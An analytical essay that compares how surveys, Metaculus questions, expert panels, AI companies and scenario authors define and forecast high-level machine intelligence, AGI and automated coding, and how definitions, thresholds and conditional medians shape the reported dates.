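Members of the public expected a similar event much sooner. *High-level machine intelligence*, part of a report by the AI governance research centre GovAI, defines HLMI as the point when machines can perform "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human (today)". The 2,000 Americans surveyed in 2018 had to ignore tasks that law or culture reserves for people. Their median estimates were a 54 percent chance by 2028, 70 percent by 2038 and 88 percent by 2068. When GovAI combined their answers using AI Impacts' method, the combined forecast reached a 50 percent chance in 2026.

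This definition gives no number for "almost all", and its "median human" is as ambiguous as Müller and Bostrom's "typical human". The phrase could mean the median member of the public or, as in Zhang's later wording, the median person paid to do the task.

GovAI doubted that the definition explained the public's early dates, partly because the gap with AI researchers was so large. It also cited a 2017 pilot survey in which the public had been similarly optimistic about what it called AI Impacts' definition. But the pilot's printed wording describes AI that can make decisions and complete tasks "as successfully as the average human can". That is far easier than doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so the pilot does not show how the public would have answered AI Impacts' question.

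Walsh's survey is better evidence for the same conclusion because it gave experts and readers of a news website a single definition. The year by which readers saw a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence was still more than 20 years earlier than the experts' year. The question format can't explain the public's earlier dates either, because GovAI asked about the probability by fixed years, which usually produces later dates.

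The year by which the public gave a 50 percent chance of machines meeting the definition has now arrived. Even on a generous reading, the definition requires machines to do better than an untrained person at laying bricks, cutting hair and changing the sheets under a hospital patient. But when something fails to happen by the year a forecaster gave it a 50 percent chance, that is only weak evidence against the forecaster.

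The dates in all three surveys are outdated. Respondents gave them in 2018 and 2019, years before ChatGPT, and AI Impacts' forecast date for machines doing every task moved 18 years earlier between 2022 and 2024. Nobody has published a newer survey that asks the same people about both 90 and 99 percent, so the old answers are still useful for estimating the time between thresholds.

### Why the last few percent matter

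Forecasts for 90 and 99 percent can be decades apart even when the forecasters agree about everything except the threshold. Suppose that for each task there is a year in which machines become able to do it, and that these years follow a logistic distribution, which produces an S-shaped curve. Half of all tasks become automatable by 2035, and the scale, which determines how widely the years are spread, is 10 years. Both numbers are invented. The share of tasks that machines can do by year *t* is then

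*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*t* − 2035)/10)).

This curve shows a share of tasks, not a probability. The imaginary forecaster who draws it has no doubts at all about the future. To find the year in which machines reach a given share, she rearranges the formula:

*t* = 2035 + 10 × ln(*S* / (1 − *S*)).

| Share of tasks | Year, with a scale of 10 years | Year, with a scale of 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2035 | 2035 |
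| 90 percent | 2057 | 2042 |
| 99 percent | 2081 | 2049 |
| 99.9 percent | 2104 | 2056 |

Going from 90 to 99 percent means automating nine-tenths of the remaining tasks, and so does going from 99 to 99.9 percent. Each step takes about 23 years with a scale of 10 years, and about seven with a scale of three. The short scale fits a single general system that can learn nearly any job, while the long one fits separate breakthroughs for each kind of work. People who agree on the date for half of all tasks but disagree about the scale can be almost 50 years apart on the date for 99.9 percent.

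The curve never reaches 100 percent, so a forecaster who wants a date for "all" tasks has to decide when the remainder is small enough to ignore. She could choose the year when only one task is left. The same curve gives 2104 if her list has 1,000 tasks, 2127 if it has 10,000, and 2173 if it has a million.

Dividing tasks more finely moves the forecast date for "all" later, because people who judge a broad task tend to overlook some of its parts. Someone might tick off "teach a maths lesson" once software explains fractions well, but a longer list would also include noticing that a pupil is copying, calming a child who has had bad news and getting everyone out when the fire alarm rings. In principle, the date should not change, because a machine that can do a whole task can also do its parts.

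The way tasks are divided also affects lower thresholds. Suppose a bookkeeper has ten tasks and machines can do five of them, or 50 percent. Splitting one of those five, preparing invoices, into 11 tasks, one for each kind of customer, raises the share to 15 out of 20, or 75 percent. Gruetzemacher's survey has this problem because it counts "unique tasks". Weighting tasks by the hours people spend on them would avoid it.

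Gruetzemacher's respondents expected the last few percent of tasks to take longer, relative to earlier ones, than the invented curve implies. On that curve, machines take 22 years to go from 50 to 90 percent of tasks and another 24 to reach 99 percent. The years by which respondents gave a 50 percent chance of reaching each level were 13 years apart for 50 and 90 percent of tasks, and 25 years apart for 90 and 99 percent. The comparison is loose because these are separate forecasts, but it suggests that respondents expected a small set of tasks to remain unautomated for a long time.

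### Measuring success on text-based tasks

By 2026, researchers could measure how much work AI does well instead of only asking for opinions. Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 models will succeed at most text-based tasks 88 to 97 percent of the time. These percentages are success rates, so they don't show whether machines will soon pass the 90 percent threshold, which refers to the share of tasks that machines can do.

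Mertens and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to screen O\*NET's catalogue, keeping tasks where it estimated that AI could save at least 10 percent of a worker's time. They then produced realistic examples of 6,648 of those tasks and had several language models from a set of 41 attempt each one. People with experience of the job scored the results from 1 to 9, where 7 or more means a manager would accept the work without edits.

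The screening left out purely physical tasks and others where a language model could save little time. The repair tasks that remained were ones that involve text, such as writing up a fault. This is why models did best in installation, maintenance and repair, where workers accepted 69 percent of the results, and worst in legal work, where they accepted just under 50 percent.

A success rate also differs from a share of tasks. A model that succeeds 92 percent of the time might do 92 tasks out of 100 perfectly and always fail at the other eight. Or it might fail at each of the 100 on 8 percent of attempts. In the first case, an employer could hand over 92 tasks. In the second, someone would have to check all the work, so the machine would not be "unaided" in AI Impacts' sense on any task.

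The projection of 88 to 97 percent is for work that only just meets the minimum requirements, a score of 7. For a score of 9, which means better than the average worker, the projection is 78 to 91 percent. The lower range is more relevant to AI Impacts' definition, which requires machines to be better than human workers, but neither range measures whether the machine is cheaper.

The last few percent take a long time here too. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. In the third quarter of 2025, the best models failed about 30 percent of the time on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. If that rate halves every 2.5 years, the success rate at the minimum standard reaches 99 percent in about 2038 and 99.9 percent in about 2046. Mertens and colleagues describe their projection for 2030 as an upper bound that assumes recent trends continue,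 so progress could well be slower.

### Whole projects instead of single tasks

AI does much worse when it must deliver a complete piece of work. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built a benchmark called the Remote Labor Index. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that human evaluators compare each AI result with a paid professional's work. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

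When the index came out in late 2025, the best AI agent had an automation rate of 2.5 percent. The projects take about 25 hours on average, but their length alone doesn't explain the low score. Mertens and colleagues found that success falls only slowly as tasks get longer. Their fitted curve implies that workers would accept a little over half of the results on text-based tasks of 25 hours. The index sets a stricter standard, and many of its projects require drawings, 3D models or video instead of text.

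Scores have since risen very quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent less than eight months after the launch. Part of that increase came from better software around the models. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic published a score of 41.3 percent for its new model, Fable 5.2, compared with about 21 percent each for its own Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic has an obvious interest in how that comparison turns out.

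Hinchcliffe notes that the best score has doubled roughly every three months, but that this may not continue, since a percentage cannot exceed 100. A logistic curve stays below 100 percent. If the best score followed one from 2.5 percent to 41.3 percent over a year, it would pass 90 percent about nine months later and 99 percent about nine months after that. The scale of such a curve is less than four months, compared with ten years in the invented example. Two points are not enough to establish that the scores follow this curve, and the last few projects may be unusually hard. Still, if automation across the whole economy rose at anything like this pace, the choice between 90 and 99 percent would hardly matter.

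The best model currently fails on more than half of these projects, all of which people can do remotely at a computer. Zhang's definition also counts physical work, so machines are still well short of its "more than 90 percent" threshold.

Partial credit can make AI look closer to doing a job than it is. A chart with the right data and the wrong labels may earn two-thirds of the marks, but someone still has to fix it before publication. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on work that staff at Epoch AI, a research organisation, do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch then tested six models, including these two newer ones, and that none met the standard it expects of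 an employee.

### How much of their own work people expect AI to do

Anthropic has also asked people about their own jobs. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers that US adults and Anthropic staff gave in August 2026. Over half of the staff, but only 5 percent of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030.

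*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the study by Park (2026), reports that the question was about working hours. Counting hours solves the bookkeeper's problem, because splitting a task into 11 parts doesn't change how long it takes. It also means rare tasks hardly count, however difficult they are. An employee who works five days a week and expects AI to do 80 percent of that work still expects to have a full day's work left, so even this forecast falls short of automating the job.

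On average, Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to do 75 percent of their working hours by 2030, while US workers expected 28 percent. The staff mostly develop or sell software, so some of the difference must come from the kind of work people do. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese news report, notes that US workers in the skilled trades, production and transport expected the lowest shares. But US workers in computing, engineering and science expected only 33 percent, and regular AI users among them expected 40 percent, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. Comparing people with similar jobs and habits therefore reduces the gap from 47 points to about 35.

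The two groups largely agree about what AI can do today and differ mainly over how fast it will improve. About a quarter of each thought AI could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a skilled professional. Nine in ten of the staff expected it to be able to by 2027, compared with 38 percent of US adults.

Anthropic's staff work with the newest models every day, sometimes before release, so they have information most workers lack. They also work for a company whose value depends largely on what people expect AI to do in future, as TecnoAndroid points out, and they were answering their employer's own poll. Neither fact shows who is right. In a separate Anthropic survey, half of Claude users said AI could already handle half of their work, according to The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*, which is well above what the average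 US worker expects by 2030. People who choose to use AI may, however, have jobs that suit it.

The figures for US workers also have weaknesses. The respondents came from an online panel that people join voluntarily, so adults who don't use the internet couldn't take part. Park adds that 12 to 21 percent of the US adults answered "don't know", depending on the question, and that the analysis left them out. The staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option.

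## Definitions with rules for settling the question: Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute

Survey organisers need a definition only to tell respondents what event to imagine, and nobody will have to rule on whether machines have met AI Impacts' "every task" definition. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, awards its users points for accurate forecasts, so someone must eventually declare that the event has happened and give it a date. Each question therefore has resolution criteria, written rules that specify what counts as the event and who decides in a dispute.

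In practice, a question's resolution criteria define what is being forecast, whatever its title. For example, a question titled "When will robots replace waiters?" might resolve as soon as one robot carries ten plates across a busy restaurant without dropping any. Someone who expects restaurants to employ waiters for another fifty years might still answer "next year", because that answer would score well under the criteria. A newspaper that reported only the title and the date would mislead readers about when robots will replace waiters.

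### The criteria for two kinds of general AI

Metaculus has one question on when the first "weakly general AI system" will be devised, tested and publicly announced, and another on when the first "general AI system" will be. The criteria for the weaker system appear in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, an early version of the question. Those for the stronger system appear in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a site where people bet play money.

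| | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes text, images and audio files |
| Language or knowledge | Score at least 90 percent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | Score at least 75 percent on every task, and 90 percent on average, in a question-and-answer dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues |
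| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full maths section of an SAT exam from about 2015 to 2020, using only images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve at least 90 percent of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming problems, counting only one answer to each |
| Acting in an environment | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions, given suitable robotic hardware |
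| People who could do all this | A typical college-educated person, easily | At least some people |

The Loebner Prize was an annual contest for conversational programs, and its organisers reserved the silver medal for a program that judges could not tell from a person in a typed conversation. In an adversarial Turing test, the judges ask difficult questions to expose the machine. The Winograd Schema Challenge tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The cat couldn't get through the flap because it was too narrow", "it" refers to the flap, but changing "narrow" to "fat" makes "it" refer to the cat.

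Most of the survey definitions leave open whether one system must do everything. Both Metaculus questions require a single unified system, which should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, or to report its progress while it plays the game or builds the car. This rules out four specialised programs presented as one.

A developer can settle either question by demonstrating a system that meets all the criteria, or by making a "confident credible statement" that an existing system could meet them. The question's author and two AI experts he chooses can also settle it by majority vote. For the weaker system, they vote only if there is a dispute. The official date is the day the public could first learn about the system and its abilities, even if the decision comes much later.

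A developer's statement may therefore be enough to settle a question, but only if it addresses the criteria. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there" on AGI, and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. These statements would not settle either question because, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, neither man named a definition or a test.

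### Which tests can AI systems already pass?

According to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, said in a March post that AI had already met three of the four criteria for the weaker system. By his count, GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd test and GPT-4 the SAT, which left only the Atari game.

The count is too generous. It relies on three different models where the question requires one, although newer models can presumably do what their predecessors could. Blockchain.News also reports about 75 percent accuracy on the SAT, but the criterion is a 75th-percentile score, which means doing better than three-quarters of students. The requirement that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams is harder to check. A company that trains a model on much of the web may not know how many exams the data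 contained, though fewer than ten seems unlikely.

Results from a similar test suggest that current systems might manage the Atari game. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark requires a system to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions in words. According to AGI Society, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9 percent with software that preserved the model's reasoning from one step to the next. On 96 percent of the levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person. But *Montezuma's Revenge* also requires well-timed jumps, and the ARC-AGI-3 results don't show that Astra would learn them within 100 hours of play.

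There is less evidence for the stronger system. A language model cannot attempt the model car task without a robot. For Turing's original imitation game, AGI Society lists only evidence from earlier GPT models, so apparently nobody had repeated even the best-known test with Astra. A question can stay open either because every system has failed the test or because nobody has run it in the form the rules require.

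### How the dates have moved

Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into one probability curve for each question. The table shows the date by which the combined forecast gave the event a 50 percent chance of happening, as recorded on three occasions. The brackets show the 25 and 75 percent dates where available.

| Day of the forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) |
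| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 (November 2026 to March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029 to June 2041) |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |

The first row comes from *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), which Metaculus displayed with the question about the stronger system. By the following June, Metaculus users had moved their forecast date for the weaker system eight months later and their date for the stronger one four months earlier. Over the next four months, the date for the weaker system moved almost ten months earlier and the date for the stronger one more than two years earlier. OpenAI released Astra during that period, which may have contributed to the change.

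In the October 2026 forecast, the 25 percent date for the weaker system is 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some users may not have updated their forecasts. But a past date could also be reasonable, because the rules allow judges to decide later that a system announced in September or earlier met the criteria. For example, a user who thinks Astra could explore all 24 rooms if someone let it try has a reason to assign some probability to a past date.

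In 2023, the 50 percent date for the weaker system was January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. About a year earlier, it had been October 2042. The Decoder described weakly general AI as a system that can perform all the tasks a typical college graduate can easily perform. The criteria require only four such tasks and leave out others, such as packing a suitcase or noticing that a friend is upset.

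### What a short list of tests leaves out

None of the eight criteria concerns a job. A system could meet them all and still be unable to manage a hotel's bookings for a month, because the only long tests are a two-hour conversation and a video game. The criteria also set no limit on cost. For the adversarial Turing test and the model car, one successful demonstration is enough. A robot that failed to assemble nineteen model cars and then completed the twentieth would meet that criterion, even though it would be too unreliable for factory work.

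The tests could also exclude a system that many people would call AGI. To pass a Turing test, a machine may have to make typing mistakes and pretend not to know the population of every country. Training a model to admit to being an AI makes it less likely to pass. An AI system that could do all the world's office work but could not control a robot would not settle the question about the stronger system.

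Traders in a tiny play-money market on Manifold, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76 percent chance that the system that settles the stronger question will not be general enough to count as AGI. The market settles according to whether its creator feels comfortable calling that system AGI. The creator can consider abilities that nobody thought to test in advance, but traders have to guess what the creator will think.

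### AGI when most of a panel agrees

The Forecasting Research Institute also relies on judgment, but that of a whole panel. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly collects forecasts from AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy researchers and superforecasters, and compares them with answers from the public. In April and May 2026, the institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It also asked in which year this would happen, if at all.

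The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that can outperform "the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation". The system must do so on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and must cost at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

Under this definition, a machine must outperform a translator who is better than 90% of colleagues, but it may fail at a tenth of what translators do. It may also cost five times as much as the translator, so AGI could exist for years before it made financial sense for employers to use it. AI Impacts, by contrast, requires machines to be cheaper than people. The institute compares machines with professionals as they performed in 2025, so the standard does not rise if AI tools make people better at their jobs.

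A footnote to the published results defines the milestone differently, as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Beating the best translator in the world is harder than beating one at the 90th percentile, but the footnote mentions no cost limit, and a system could meet its definition while failing completely in a few occupations. The Forecasting Research Institute presents the forecasts alongside the longer definition, so that one is safer to quote with the dates.

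The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this would happen, the median expert expected agreement by 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80 percent and, under the same assumption, expected agreement by 2047.

### Why 2050 is not the 50 percent year

The year 2050 is a conditional median. It divides the probability in half only among futures in which the panel agrees before 2100. To find the outright probability, we have to multiply by the chance that one of those futures occurs:

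P(agreement by 2050) = P(agreement before 2100) × P(agreement by 2050, if it comes before 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

The experts' answers therefore imply about a 40 percent chance by 2050, and the superforecasters' answers imply the same chance by 2047. The other dates convert in the same way.

| By the year | Chance if agreement comes before 2100 | Outright chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25 percent | 20 percent |
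| 2050 | 50 percent | 40 percent |
| 2065 | 75 percent | 60 percent |
| End of 2099 | 100 percent | 80 percent |

The experts' outright chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5 percent. That is halfway between the values for 2050 and 2065, so if the probability rises evenly between those years, the outright date is about 2057 or 2058. A forecaster with the same conditional median but less confidence that the panel would ever agree would have a later outright date. At 50 percent confidence, it would be the end of the century.

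These conversions are approximate because they multiply medians from two different questions. Suppose three panelists put the chance of agreement before 2100 at 60, 80 and 95 percent, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it happens before 2100, at 50, 20 and 90 percent. The medians are 80 and 50 percent, which multiply to 40 percent. But multiplying each panelist's two answers gives 30, 16 and 86 percent, with a median of 30 percent. The institute could calculate the exact figure from the individual answers.

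Even the Forecasting Research Institute's heading for these results gives 2050 as the median forecast for AGI without mentioning the condition or the panel's agreement. Readers who compare that date with AI Impacts' 50 percent years are comparing a conditional date with unconditional ones.

The institute also asked the panel how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. On average, experts gave a 24 percent chance that AI's effect would match that of agriculture and an 11 percent chance that it would reach the top level, that of the rise of humans. The combined 35 percent is higher than the outright chance of about 20 percent that the panel agrees by 2039 that AGI exists. The first figure is an average and the second is based on medians, but the difference suggests that some experts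 think AI could transform society before most of the panel would call it AGI.

### A forecast of opinion

Settling a question by vote avoids the problems of a short list of tests. Panelists can consider whether a system is reliable, handles unusual cases and does well outside benchmarks. But they are then forecasting a change in opinion, which may come later than the change in AI. A panelist who expects AGI in 2045, followed by five years of argument about it, should answer 2050.

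If the panel would never call something AGI by mistake, its agreement implies that AGI exists. The rule on stricter events then implies that AGI is at least as likely to exist by any given year as the panel is to have agreed by that year. But the panel could agree too early, in which case the rule does not apply. No one knows who would vote in 2050 either, because the institute has planned its surveys only until 2028.

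An earlier LEAP question caused a dispute over what such forecasts mean. In its first survey, in summer 2025, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked what percentage of panelists would then choose each description as the best match for reality. The average expert answer for rapid progress was 23 percent, which the institute reported as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress.

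Critics objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A panelist could be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23 percent of her colleagues to call it rapid. She would answer 23 percent, though she sees no chance of rapid progress. Another panelist could see a 23 percent chance of progress so fast that everyone would call it rapid, and otherwise expect nobody to. The average share he expects is also 23 percent, which matches his probability only because he expects the panel to be unanimous in either case.

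A researcher who had worked on the report defended the question, arguing that a vote provides a definite answer, so the institute can reward people for predicting it accurately, and that the method draws on research into the accuracy of crowds. The institute nevertheless corrected the report and its announcement to say that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario as the closest to reality.

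The critics also thought that even the "slow" scenario was ambitious. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. People who expected less had no lower option. The researcher replied that these people could still choose "slow" as the best match, and added that some panelists thought AI had already reached this level. If experts cannot agree whether a fairly concrete description is already true, a vote on AGI could stay divided for a long time.

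The 2026 question about AGI asks for the probability that a majority will agree, so its 80 percent is the probability of a majority opinion, not the share of people who hold that opinion.

### From capable machines to lost jobs

Even if everyone agreed that machines could do most human work, it would not be clear how many people would lose their jobs. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) put this question to academic economists, staff at AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Each person forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, first without any assumption about AI and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030.

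The scenarios match those in the LEAP dispute. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses all freelance software engineers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers, and can write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and negotiate the contract for it. Robots can help in any home or factory in the world. Karger and colleagues counted AI as having an ability only if it could perform as cheaply and reliably as people do today, which is stricter on cost than LEAP's definition of AGI. Like AI Impacts' milestones, the scenarios describe what AI can do rather than how widely it is used.

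The average economist gave a 61.4 percent chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030. Yet without any assumption about AI, the median respondent in each group forecast economic growth of only 2.5 percent a year, compared with 2.0 percent in typical medium-run forecasts by government agencies and private forecasters. Economists attributed their caution to slow adoption, an ageing population, possible shortages of infrastructure and the gradual effects of earlier technologies.

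Assuming rapid progress, economists expected growth of 3.5 percent. They also forecast that the labour force participation rate (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) would fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050. Respondents attributed only about half of the fall to AI, and Karger and colleagues equate that half to around 10 million lost jobs.

Even without AI, the participation rate would fall to about 58 or 59 percent, mostly because the population is ageing. AI would therefore have removed about 6 percent of the workforce two decades after becoming better than people at most cognitive and physical tasks. These economists do not expect work to end when AI reaches such a milestone.

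The economists could be wrong, since nobody has ever observed an economy with such machines. Their forecasts for the rapid scenario vary much more than their ordinary forecasts. The changes they expect have precedents, such as US growth after the Second World War and the participation rate before women entered the workforce in large numbers, and economists who rely on precedent will find it hard to predict something unprecedented. Job losses also may not show up in the participation rate, because people who lose their jobs and keep looking for work still count as part of the labour force.

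Some forecasters expect far more disruption. The median forecast on Metaculus is that 39.7 percent of Americans will have a job five years after AGI, compared with roughly 60 percent in recent years. This figure excludes people looking for work, so it could fit with a participation rate of 55 percent, but only if more than a quarter of the labour force were unemployed. However, only 28 people had made a forecast, and the middle half of the forecast ranged from 17.7 to 55.6 percent.

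Experts could disagree about employment because they expect AI to improve at different speeds, or because they expect different effects from the same AI. Karger and colleagues separated the two statistically and found that most of the long-run disagreement comes from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, rather than about how fast AI will improve.

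## Cognitive work or AI research only: definitions used by AI companies and scenario authors

AI companies and writers of detailed scenarios of AI's future often forecast narrower events than AI Impacts does. Some leave out physical work, and others include only AI research or even just coding. By the rule on stricter events, a consistent forecaster cannot give a later date when work is left out of the definition. How much earlier the date becomes depends on how hard the forecaster thinks the omitted work is.

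### "Most economically valuable work"

The best-known company definition is in OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Physical work such as laying bricks or picking fruit is economically valuable, so it counts. But a system only has to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, not all of it, so it might qualify without being able to do either.

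Suppose desk work accounts for 45 percent of a country's working hours and 60 percent of its wages. An AI system that outperforms people at all desk work but can't do physical work then outperforms them at most work measured by wages, but less than half measured by hours. OpenAI doesn't specify how to measure work. "Economically valuable" suggests using wages or prices, which would make it easier for a system without a body to qualify wherever office workers are well paid.

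A further problem is that AI changes prices. If software does bookkeeping for almost nothing, bookkeeping becomes a tiny part of the economy and the work that still needs people becomes a larger part. A system could therefore do most of the work by value at 2018 prices but much less at the prices that follow its release. It is also unclear whether unpaid work counts. Looking after one's own children has economic value, since the alternative is paying a nursery, and including such work would add a lot of physical work.

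Looser versions of the definition are common. Another OpenAI page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans" and doesn't mention work. Fortune (2025) paraphrased OpenAI's definition as doing most economically valuable "cognitive tasks" at least as well as a human. A system without a body could meet that version more easily, because it leaves out physical work and requires only that the system match people.

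### A contract that depended on AGI

For years, Microsoft also stood to lose some of its rights to OpenAI's models if OpenAI reached AGI. It had received those rights, and a share of OpenAI's revenue, in return for investing in the company. Their contract used the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026).

A contract like this needs resolution criteria as much as a Metaculus question does. According to Fortune, OpenAI alone could at first decide that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so too early. Willison, a software developer who traced the history of the clause, quotes a report that documents OpenAI gave to investors also linked AGI to the ability to generate the profits it owed them, about 100 billion dollars. Profits are easier to measure than "most" work, but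 a company could earn that much by selling chatbot advertisements while people still did nearly every job.

In October 2025 the companies agreed that OpenAI could still declare AGI, but that an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI announced that the revenue share would last until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft secured access to OpenAI's models until 2032, whether or not they counted as AGI.

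Microsoft and OpenAI dropped the clause six months later. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) published on 27 April 2026, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap, and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032. OpenAI (2026) announced the same amendment and stressed its "greater predictability". According to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), there is no longer a panel, and OpenAI no longer has to announce that it has reached AGI. Someone familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times that the company had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty".

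So when OpenAI's president said "we're there" on AGI five months later, the remark did not affect these payments. The two companies had billions of dollars at stake and had tried several ways to settle whether AGI exists before choosing fixed dates instead.

### Fifteen forecasts of cognitive automation

In *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasting tools, compares forecasts under the definition "Most purely cognitive labor is automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans". Compared with AI Impacts' HLMI, this definition adds speed, drops physical work and covers "most" labor instead of "every" task, although the paper's title uses "all".

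The chart plots the median dates of 15 forecasters on a scale from 2026 to 2046. The newest forecasts are from April 2026. The forecasters include Metaculus, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*. Most of them moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. Several moved theirs later during 2025, and everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved theirs earlier again.

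These forecasters didn't all use FutureSearch's definition. The author included anyone whose definition seemed close enough to be informative, and concedes that for some of them this is "a bit of a stretch". Kokotajlo and Lifland use "AGI" for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which requires much more skill across a wider range of tasks than FutureSearch's definition. Neither of the Metaculus questions on general AI mentions labour or cost. Amodei predicts "powerful AI", which he describes first by its "pure intelligence". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* treats this prediction as too imprecise to test and works out a testable version.

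The chart still shows how each person's view has changed, provided that person kept the same definition. It is much weaker evidence that one forecaster is more optimistic than another. Kokotajlo's date would probably have been earlier if he had answered about "most" cognitive labour at the level of ordinary workers.

### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project's first major milestone, the automated coder, covers only software engineering. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, define it as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

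This definition compares losing a company's engineers with losing its AI, so the engineers can still be useful when the milestone is met. Suppose the engineers could finish 100 projects a year without AI, the AI could finish 120 without engineers, and together they finish 500. The company would rather lose the engineers, so it has an automated coder, even though laying them off would reduce its output by 380 projects a year. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) nevertheless describes the milestone as "full automation of coding", which sounds as if the company would have no reason to employ engineers.

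The table shows how the two best-known forecasters have changed their 50 percent years during 2026. The last row comes from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In August, Kokotajlo and Lifland disagreed much more about the latest plausible date for an automated coder than about the earliest. Their dates for a 10 percent chance were January and June 2027, but their dates for a 90 percent chance were April 2030 for Kokotajlo and October 2070 for Lifland. The forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible, which is a substantial condition now that Amodei has called on the industry to slow down.

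Lifland's August forecast is already out of date. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a harder milestone, AI that can replace the best human AI researchers, in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. AI research involves a lot of coding, so they should also expect an automated coder by then.

### Task length, coding speed and revenue

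The group has used three kinds of evidence to estimate how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) an automated coder would need. A model then simulates when a company will reach that amount.

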